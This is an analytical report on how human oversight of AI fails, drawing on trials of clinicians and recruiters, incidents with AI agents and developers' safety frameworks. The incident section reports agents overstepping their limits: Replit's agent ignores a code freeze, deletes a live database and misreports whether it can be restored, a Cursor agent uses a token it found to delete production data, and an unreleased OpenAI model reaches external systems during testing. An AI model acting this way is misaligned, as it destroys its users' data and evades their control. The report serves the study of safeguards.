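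The trial had no group without AI and no group without training, so it could not measure whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice, or how much the training helped. It showed that 20 hours of training and more than 12 minutes per case were not enough to protect doctors from the errors.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin conditions without help. After answering, they saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, along with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

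The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the AI clearly helped overall. But in the 48 decisions where the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, doctors kept their own answer only 65% of the time. They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

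These figures can be compared with the reliance model's invented office, where caseworkers caught 60% of errors before they had an automatic check. If the caseworkers lost a third of that ability, as the doctors did overall, a check that stops 40% of errors would leave the office slightly better off. If they lost two-thirds, as the doctors did when the sources seemed convincing, the office would be worse off than with no check. The comparison is rough because reading a payslip is very different from diagnosing a rash.

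The sources were not assigned at random, so they may not have been what changed the doctors' minds. A doctor who already doubted their own answer may have been more willing to see support for CORA's. But randomised evidence also suggests that explanations are a weak defence against AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong answers. The same review cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it.

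Experience helps reviewers more, but wrong suggestions still have a large effect on experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
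|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

### Recruiters and lenders overseeing a biased system

Discrimination is much harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because it may be impossible to see in any single decision.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose whom to hire or lend to, with or without an AI recommendation. One AI system was designed to prevent discrimination by gender and nationality, and another to be as accurate as possible. The second favoured men and Germans. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the accuracy-focused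 system from discriminating. With the fairer system, choices were less biased by gender but still reflected participants' own biases.

The professionals could have been careful and still produced this result, because a single recommendation to hire a man looks the same whether or not the system is biased. Suppose that a fair system recommends the man in 50% of evenly matched pairs and a biased one does so in 65%. A reviewer would need to tally about 85 such pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias with the usual statistical test. The employer can do this from its records much more easily than an individual recruiter can.

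Human review also failed to stop a more obvious bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people each reviewed four sets of five candidates and chose three from each set to interview, with four minutes per set. Without AI, or with a neutral AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. In the most extreme version, the AI recommended only candidates from that group. Some people followed biased recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

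The researchers had to match the candidates' work histories for quality to isolate the effect of race, so people gave up little by accepting the AI's choice. They might resist more if the AI recommended someone plainly unqualified. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand increased the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%, so a prompt like this can help a little.

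Recruiters have done better where they could look beyond the AI's list. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared shortlists on a measure of gender fairness, where higher scores are better. AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Candidates whom recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, and candidates they found through their own searches scored 0.813. Combining the recommendations with manual searching gave the fairest result. These recruiters could find people the AI had left out, whereas participants in the other two experiments could only choose among the candidates they were shown.

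### What a reviewer needs

Review can also do harm by replacing right answers with wrong ones. Let a be the share of AI outputs that are right, c the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and d the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review makes the final decisions more accurate when

(1 − a)c > ad

If an AI is right 70% of the time and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors, review improves accuracy as long as the reviewer spoils fewer than about 17% of the right outputs. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer corrects the same share of errors, the limit is about 2%. A more accurate system therefore needs a more careful reviewer, although the job looks easier because errors are rare.

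The skin study may have passed that limit. CORA was right on about 88% of the questions that three doctors rated, while the doctors scored 82.6% overall, so they would probably have done better by copying it. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. It also notes that people often override algorithms even when told the algorithm is more accurate. This is a serious objection to requiring human review everywhere, but human review has purposes besides average accuracy. A claimant like Rosa also needs someone who can hear her explanation and correct a mistake.

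Good review depends first on access to the original evidence, such as Rosa's payslip. Seeing it before the assistant's answer might help the caseworker form an independent view, but research on the order is limited. Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, using a system in which the clinician and the AI made separate assessments, which the AI then compared. *AI Consilium* reports that clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This average improvement does not show which order makes it easier to reject a wrong answer.

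Reviewers also need to know what counts as an error. In interviews after the European experiment, participants said they generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act expects overseers to protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. This standard is difficult to apply because EU discrimination law relies heavily on context and judges' intuition, so an overseer cannot simply adopt the supplier's statistical definition of fairness.

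An organisation can make the reviewer's job more manageable by describing it in advance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the example of software that scores recorded job interviews. It sets out the task, the system's inputs and outputs, and the main risk, that the software scores applicants below their real suitability. In Rosa's office, "check that the pay period matches the payslip" would be a more useful instruction than "review the refusal".

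The time a reviewer needs depends on how hard an answer is to verify. If checking a payslip takes five minutes, 100 refusals take one caseworker more than eight hours. An office that allows 30 seconds per refusal leaves most of the payslips unchecked. The experiments above do not show how much extra time would help, because none of them compared shorter and longer reviews.

Finally, the correction has to take effect. In these experiments, a participant's final answer was the one that counted. Rosa's caseworker marked her claim for payment, but the mailing software sent the refusal anyway. A trial of reviewers' judgement would not detect that failure unless it also checked the letter that the claimant received.

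### From an afternoon's review to months of work

The Indian trials followed real payments under ordinary conditions. In Andhra Pradesh, villages that had switched to the new system had used it for more than 14 months on average by the time of the survey. The experiments on human review were far shorter. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had 16 minutes in all to choose candidates, and the doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for their cases.

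These experiments also contained many more errors than most offices would accept. Half of the recommendations in Pakistan's flawed set were wrong, as were 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten. Such frequent errors should make people suspicious and more likely to catch a mistake. In routine work, reviewers may see so few errors that they stop looking. Dratsch and colleagues started with ten correct suggestions to build trust. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time at random, a caseworker has an 82% chance of starting with ten correct answers and a 36% chance of starting with 50. Ordinary use could therefore build at least as much trust as the experiment did.

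Other differences could make routine review better than these results suggest. A caseworker who has read thousands of files may learn that the assistant struggles with four-weekly pay, which nobody could learn from six cases. She can also phone an employer or ask a colleague. She knows that a wrong refusal will leave someone without food, whereas the doctors were working on fictitious patients and had less reason to double-check.

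Practice helps reviewers only if they find out about their mistakes. A caseworker who wrongly approves a refusal may never learn of the mistake if the claimant gives up. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI.

An office could measure the effect of routine. Each month it could put 50 files with known errors among the real ones, intercept the resulting letters, and count how many errors the caseworkers had corrected. If they caught 30 in the first month and 15 in the sixth, the drop would probably not be due to chance. The office could then randomly assign half of the caseworkers to see the payslip before the assistant's answer, and see whether they stayed more alert than the rest over the next six months.

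## Incident reports from AI assistants and agents

Companies that use AI agents learn about their safeguards more often from accidents than from deliberate tests, such as planting known errors in files to measure how many reviewers catch. An agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions, such as editing files or running commands on a server, as well as answer questions. When an agent deletes something important, the owner usually notices quickly and may complain in public, and the supplier often replies. These exchanges can show in detail which checks were unfinished, though both sides may slant their accounts to protect their reputations.

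### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a program. A software company can enforce a freeze by having its servers reject changes, but Lemkin's freeze existed only as text. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions required the agent to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin repeated the order, eleven times in capital letters by SaaStr's count, but the agent kept making changes. SaaStr concluded that nobody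 could enforce a real freeze on Replit at the time.

The agent then saw what appeared to be an empty database and ran a database command without asking. It later wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible account whether or not it is true.

The command could destroy live data because Replit gave each app one database for previews, testing and live use. Lemkin had assumed each app had at least two. Assuming the freeze would hold was less dangerous, since he had already watched the agent break it. If he had known about the single database, he could have kept a copy of the data elsewhere.

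Two months earlier, Replit (2025) had described a new release as "all about safety and security". The release let users go back through a project's history to recover from mistakes. It also let them leave the setup of a database to the agent. The list of new features did not include a separate database for live data, and users who had left the setup to the agent had little reason to ask how many databases there were.

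When Lemkin asked the agent about restoring the deleted data, it told him that he could not. Fortune reports that he recovered the data himself, so Replit did have a working fallback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget.

The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin, noting that Replit's quick-start guide described the restore function and that he had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also considered "production" too grand a word for a quickly made pet project. Heise likewise describes the app as a demo, though one with real data. The criticism is fair about the restore function, which Lemkin could have looked up. It is weaker on the shared database, because Masad himself called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible.

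| Safeguard | State in July 2025 | What Replit did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Separate database for live data | Missing | Began separating the databases automatically |
| Code freeze | A written instruction that the system did not enforce | Added a planning mode, in which users can talk to the agent without changing any code |
| Permission before each change | A written instruction that the system did not enforce | Blocked the agent from modifying the live database |
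| Restore function | Working, but unknown to the agent | Gave the agent access to Replit's documentation and made restoring easier |

The separate database is the strongest of these repairs because it works whatever the agent does. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read live data only through a read-only copy. It can still change the structure of the development database, and Replit applies those changes to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them. If the agent has renamed a column and the user does not confirm that it is a rename, publishing deletes the data in that column. The last check is therefore a person reading a warning, and it has the weaknesses that reviewers showed in the randomised trials.

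In July 2025, Replit expected its newer database system to cover all users within weeks. Under the older system, anyone who copied an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit did not shut down the last of these shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

The planning mode does not enforce a freeze either, as SaaStr noted at the time. Users can talk to the agent there without it changing code, but it can do so again once they leave that mode.

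According to the 2025 guide, restoring an earlier version would also undo changes to the database. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* states that restoring an earlier version now leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and that restoring the live database is a separate procedure. This default is sensible, since a shop that undoes a day's programming does not want to lose a day's orders. But someone who remembers the old behaviour could restore an earlier version and wrongly believe that the data has been restored too.

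### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental firms. The company's founder describes the incident in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

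To do this, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also let the holder delete live data at Railway, which hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds. Cursor and PocketOS had both given the agent written rules against destructive actions, but as with Lemkin's freeze, nothing enforced them.

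Railway had a safeguard against accidental deletion, but only on its website. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it. When a program sent the same request directly to Railway's servers, the deletion was immediate and permanent. Agents were most likely to send requests this way, so the delay could cover nearly all deletions without covering any made by agents. The xAI restriction on Grok's image editing was similarly incomplete, since it applied on X but not in the separate app.

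Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the job needed. On either account, PocketOS had stored a token with full access while believing that its access was narrow.

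The backups caused a second disagreement. Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so Crane believed they had been deleted too. The newest other copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

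Railway also kept copies at another site in case of a disaster such as a data centre failure. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. As in Lemkin's case, the data could be recovered, but the people who needed it had been led to think it couldn't. This was of little use to the rental firms on Saturday, when nobody could confirm a recovery.

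Railway's chief executive first replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and added, "We have evals for this". Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves, and Abdelwahab describes some for Railway's own assistant, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. If the chief executive meant those tests, they could not have covered another company's agent that bypassed the assistant.

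Crane was an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers, and Railway was defending its product, but they largely agree about the remedy. Crane argued that written rules for a model are only advice and that the systems it acts on must enforce them. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and now also delays the deletion of backups, and both changes work even if an agent ignores its instructions.

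### Amazon, Kiro and the question of blame

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in mid-December 2025 that involved its own coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times first reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system, it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and another had been "small but entirely foreseeable", and that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention.

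Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error. It wrote that the outage happened because someone had set a role's access permissions wrongly, and that the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that AWS called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

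The two readings conflict less than their tone suggests. Neither side disputes that the permissions were too broad, and Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same system. But the danger of broad permissions also depends on how often their holder chooses a drastic fix. If, to use invented rates, an engineer would delete the environment in one repair out of 1,000 and an agent in one out of 50, the same settings mistake would be 20 times as dangerous with the agent. Neither Amazon nor its critics gave real rates.

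There should also have been an approval check before the deletion. An AWS spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action unless the user configures it differently, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If the senior employee was also right, the engineers had either changed that setting or approved the deletion. It is unclear from Amazon's rebuttal which they did. Managers who knew only the default setting could have believed a person was considering each step.

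The clearest evidence about the safeguards is Amazon's fixes, which include mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Before December, an engineer could apparently get that access without a second person's approval. This looks more like an absent check than a partly built one, since nobody has reported a procedure that assumed the review was taking place.

The Financial Times reported a second outage at AWS, a claim Amazon called entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. A tally of AI incidents could therefore include one or two from the same story, depending on whether it covered only AWS or all of Amazon.

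Amazon later described another case, this time from a run of outages on its shopping site. It said only one of the outages had involved AI tools. An engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI. But the engineer was the human check on the tool's advice, and advice backed by a company document may be especially hard to reject, as sourced answers seemed to be for the doctors in the skin study.

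Reports can also overstate AI's role. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a reality show weeks before its premiere. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, quotes the broadcaster's programme director, who blamed human error and said that no AI agent had acted independently. She called the failed backup the big problem, because the producers now had to edit everything again from the raw footage. A working backup would have saved the season no matter who deleted the files, and a test restore would have shown that this one did not work.

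AI can also contribute to incidents indirectly. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that AI tools have been finding security flaws faster than IT teams can handle them in their usual work, and that some of the November outages came from patches those teams rushed to install. An incident list with a single "AI involved" box would group those outages with the PocketOS deletion, although the missing safeguard was patch testing for the outages and a delay on deletions for PocketOS.

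### Gaps in Microsoft's audit logs

A missing log entry is much harder for an owner to notice than a deleted database. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's documents and answer questions about them. Microsoft tells customers who have auditing switched on that they don't need to take any extra steps to log what people do with Copilot.

In 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman found that Copilot's audit log sometimes recorded an interaction without naming the file Copilot had used. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* records that Microsoft rated the fault as important, fixed it on 17 August 2025, and reportedly chose not to notify customers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix in which the log listed the files Copilot had used.

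The repair could not restore the names that were already missing. Suppose a company learns in 2026 that a competitor has its client list, and searches the previous summer's log to see whether a departing employee opened the file through Copilot. If the company knew of the fault, it would treat finding nothing as weak evidence, in line with the log model, and would also check emails and downloads. If it had heard nothing from Microsoft, it might clear the employee without checking further. Microsoft fixed the software without telling its customers, so they had good reason to think their incomplete logs were complete.

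The harm remains hypothetical, as nobody has publicly identified an investigation that went wrong because of the fault. Such a case would be hard to find, though, because the main clue would be a missing log entry. Office 365 IT Pros cites a law firm's warning that opponents in a lawsuit may demand the files that Copilot consulted, and a lawyer who relied on the log would have missed any files it didn't name. Press coverage in August 2025 will have reached some customers, but probably not everyone who will later search that summer's records.

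A log can also be incomplete because of how a customer has set it up. In *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You*, a guide for the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, Graslie (2026) explains that five separate groups of settings control which records reach a security team, and each can fail without affecting the others. Graslie warns that many teams think they are receiving everything because Microsoft's main audit log is on. One widely used table of events covers only about 40% of the activity in the main log by default, and nothing in the data indicates that the rest is missing. If a company has not subscribed to one particular feed, its records of Copilot activity also disappear without any indication.

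Microsoft's assurance and Graslie's warning can both be true. Microsoft may automatically create a record that the customer's monitoring software never receives. Similarly, Rosa's identity check could succeed in the video supplier's system without the result ever reaching her benefits file.

The 40% is a practitioner's rough figure and will vary with the services a company uses. If the table held a random 40% of events, then under the log model an empty search should lower a suspicion only from 50% to about 38%. If the question is about Copilot and the Copilot feed is off, an empty search should not lower the suspicion at all.

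Graslie's guide includes commands for checking the settings. A company could also test the whole path by opening a harmless file through each of its tools every week and confirming that an entry arrives where analysts search. This test would find a feed that someone had switched off, but it would have found the Copilot fault only if it happened to use files in one of the ways the log failed to record.

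### What "absent" means in a study of 480 incidents

Individual cases cannot show how often safeguards are missing. To estimate this, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed those that had little to do with oversight of a system in use, such as scams and copyright disputes, which reduced 1,365 records to 480. They then compared each incident with the European Union's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, and with a voluntary risk framework from NIST. They concluded that each safeguard an organisation should have in place beforehand under these rules was missing in more than 90% of the incidents.

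The strength of that conclusion depends on how the researchers judged a safeguard to be "absent". They used software to search the published reports and the database's own labels for signs of each safeguard, and did not ask any organisation which ones it had.

| Safeguard | Counted as absent | What the software looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | 99.6% | The coding scheme gives no rule |
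| Incident response plan | 92.7% | Words about remedies or corrections |
| Accountability structure | 91.5% | Words about responsibility or investigation |
| Continuous monitoring | 90.6% | Evidence of monitoring in the reports |
| Communication protocol | 90.6% | Words about disclosure or transparency |

Companies write response plans before anything goes wrong, and a journalist covering an accident would rarely have a reason to mention one. If the story contains no word for a remedy, the method finds no sign of a plan, even if one exists. The method might also count a sentence such as "the company is investigating" as evidence of an accountability structure, even if a manager chose the investigator only after the accident.

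A public account of an incident can leave out important facts. In the PocketOS case, Railway had usable copies of the data, but anyone who read only Crane's post would have concluded that it had none. The public learned of the copies because Railway chose to write about them. Most organisations in an incident database never publish an account like that.

Plans can look much rarer than they are when reports fail to mention them. The share of reports with evidence of a plan is the share of organisations that have one multiplied by how often reports mention an existing plan. Evidence appeared in 7.3% of incidents, which would happen if 7.3% of the organisations had a plan and reports always mentioned it, or if 80% had one and reports mentioned it about 9% of the time. The study provides no way to distinguish these cases, and the second seems at least as plausible for news coverage.

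Mumtaz and colleagues note that a gap in the public record can reflect either a real failure or a limit of the reporting, and their coding scheme has a separate category for insufficient evidence. But their headline figures seem to merge this category with non-compliance. On monitoring under the AI Act, they classed 370 incidents (77.1%) as non-compliant. Their other figures imply that 45 were at least partly compliant, which leaves 65 with too little evidence to judge. Adding those 65 to the 370 gives 435, which is exactly the 90.6% that they later report as having no monitoring.

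The figure for impact assessments looks inflated in another way. It matches two positive cases out of all 480 incidents, but the researchers found that the GDPR applied to only 219. The other 261 appear to be counted as lacking an assessment that the GDPR did not require. The AI Act raises a similar problem, because the EU adopted it in June 2024 and the sample starts in 2020. A company could not have followed the Act in 2021, so "non-compliant" here means only that the reports contain no sign of the kind of monitoring the Act now describes.

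The paper's conclusion states that more than 93% of incidents lack monitoring, response plans, accountability structures and communication protocols, but none of the paper's four figures for those safeguards reaches 93%. The number may be an average, since the mean is 93.3% when the paper's other two gaps are included, which are the lack of impact assessments and the 95% of incidents that outsiders detected. An average of six rates does not show how many incidents lacked all of the safeguards, or any particular one.

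Even perfect reports would give a distorted picture, because good monitoring keeps incidents out of the database. Imagine 1,000 faults, half of them at organisations that monitor their systems and half at organisations that do not. Monitoring catches 90% of the faults it covers before anyone outside notices, so the public hears of 50 faults from the first group and all 500 from the second. Organisations without monitoring then account for about 91% of the public incidents, although they had only half of the faults. The researchers make the same point without numbers, and warn that their sample is not a census of AI failures.

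This also weakens their most striking result. Organisations had detected 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring, and 87.5% of these were at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders had found. The researchers caution that well-run organisations may be better at both detection and compliance. A more basic problem is that the software used the method of detection as one of its two signs of compliance, so an incident found through monitoring was more likely to be counted as compliant. A significance test can rule out chance as the reason for the gap, but not this overlap. The gap was much smaller under the NIST framework, 95.8% against 58.1%.

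A keyword search is also more likely to find a safeguard when a record contains more text, so a little-known incident will tend to look worse governed than a famous one. The AI Incident Database has one report on the Copilot fault, while the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* links to six articles on it. Labels can be unreliable too. The OECD entry, which is AI-generated, states that nobody had described a specific harm, but its comments on some of the articles treat the harm as having happened.

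The study is better evidence about what the public can see. When a reported AI system fails, the published record rarely shows whether anyone was monitoring it or who was responsible. This harms a person like Rosa, who cannot rely on a safeguard she cannot check. Mumtaz and colleagues also found signs in 57.5% of incidents that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system, typically after the harm. Reporters are likely to mention a withdrawal when they know of one, so omissions in the reports probably affect this figure less than the others.

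The researchers propose checking their software's coding against experts' judgement. That would correct keyword errors, but experts reading the same articles would still lack whatever information the articles left out. A regulator with the power to demand documents could instead draw 100 incidents at random and ask each organisation for the monitoring records and response plan it had on the day before the failure. If 60 could produce a plan, the true gap would be closer to 40% than to 93%.

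## Developers' documents and surveys of organisations that use AI

The study of 480 incidents used public reports to infer which safeguards organisations had. Reading what organisations publish about their safeguards, or asking them, is more direct and also covers organisations that have had no public accident. But the evidence then comes from the organisations being assessed, and they usually know which answers make them look good.

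### What developers promise before a release

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will judge whether a model is too dangerous to release and what protection it needs. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Developers also publish a system card with most major models, which describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they put in place. In principle, the framework sets the conditions for release and the system card shows that the model met them.

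The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An assistant that wrongly refused food aid to one in ten applicants in Rosa's county would fall far below that threshold. Even a developer that follows its framework exactly may have done nothing about everyday safeguards like hers.

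According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, before the company releases a model that could be dangerous, its staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges how much risk remains and advises the company's leaders, who decide. The process has no obvious standard that the safeguards must meet. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blog ailabwatch called the new version clearly better than the old one, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

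Google DeepMind's framework is also loosely worded. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google may add further monitoring, such as software that reads a model's written reasoning, if tests show that the model reasons well enough to undermine human control. Google also commits to developing a set of safeguards that "may include" monitoring, user verification and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults), so almost any mixture of these would meet the commitment.

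Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since 8 July, relies on a roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports, with rules for publishing them and having outsiders review them. The first version instead defined levels of capability and the protection each level required.

System cards are the natural place to check these promises, but developers decide which models need one. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The next day, it promised to go on publishing its safety findings with each frontier model release. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, which is a defensible reading of the term because OpenAI had more capable models at the time. But anyone who took "each frontier model" to mean "each important model" overestimated how many releases the cards would cover.

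### Two changes to the rules

Early in 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Many people had understood the earlier versions as a promise that Anthropic would stop developing or releasing models it could not make safe enough, even if other companies did not. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite writes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this, and argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

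GovAI thought, on balance, that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow. It added that the effect would depend on what Anthropic did next and how other companies reacted. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was much harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

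These two judgements are compatible. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, people who relied on a pause were relying on an assumed capability, and they could at least learn this from the rewrite. Rosa's office could likewise cross the video call out of its procedure until the link worked. But such a correction does not undo decisions people have already made.

The new roadmap raises a smaller problem of what counts as progress. In a revision entry dated 2 April 2026, Anthropic recorded that it had achieved two of its goals, which were to launch some ambitious research projects and to finish an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both may be useful, but the report does not improve any safeguard until someone acts on it. A reader who sees that two goals were achieved might think that more was in place than before.

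Another, stronger revision on 29 April lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Its effect depends on how often the trust uses these powers.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed an accident in which an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company tightened its sandboxing (isolating a program from other systems), network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework.

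Testing a model for dangerous abilities is a safeguard, but it depends on a sandbox that contains the model. Here the test gave the model an opportunity it would not otherwise have had, somewhat as the test of a new safety system did at Chernobyl, though without comparable harm. Because system cards are published with releases, outsiders would normally learn nothing about the containment of an unreleased model, and they learned of this case only because OpenAI chose to tell them. OpenAI's willingness to stop a large training run, and later to shelve a release that had done badly in alignment tests, is better evidence of a working check than anything in the framework's text.

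### What makers of AI agents disclose

Lemkin and Crane both lost databases to AI agents. The makers of such agents publish much less about safety than the developers of the underlying models do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their makers. It found no published results from the maker's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. The index counted 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, and the makers of only four had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

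Testing the language model alone is a poor substitute for testing the whole agent. The agent at PocketOS caused damage by finding and using an access token, and a test in which the model only answers questions would include neither step. Even a test of the whole agent can miss the conditions of actual use. The Index rates autonomy from level 1 to level 5, with higher levels meaning less human involvement. It places business agents at levels 1 to 2 as designed and at levels 3 to 5 once customers have deployed them. If a maker tested such an agent with a person approving each step, the results may not apply to a customer who has switched the approvals off.

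How much a maker's silence should count against it depends on how often makers that run safety tests publish the results. The log model applies here, with "published a result" in place of "left an entry". Suppose there is a 50% chance that a maker ran serious safety tests. If makers that test publish the results 90% of the time, silence lowers that chance to 9%. If they publish only 30% of the time, because they fear lawsuits or helping competitors, it falls only to 41%. Silence counts for somewhat more here because the researchers also wrote to developers. The Index is strong evidence that customers cannot check these safeguards, but because the true publication rate is unknown, it is much weaker evidence that the safeguards don't exist.

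### Monitoring policies at 11 developers

Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety and security frameworks of 11 developers to see how each planned to monitor its systems after release. They marked each practice as clearly described, vague or not mentioned. Their marks add up to the following totals.

| Practice | Clearly described | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | 8 | 2 | 1 |
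| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring of the system's output | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Red teaming (deliberate attacks to find faults) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Escalation and whistleblowing by staff | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing output back to the model | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The middle column is the most useful for finding partly built safeguards. OpenAI and Cohere both mention an incident response plan but give no operational details. Such a plan could be a rehearsed procedure with staff on call or only a heading in an unfinished document, and outsiders cannot tell which from the published statement.

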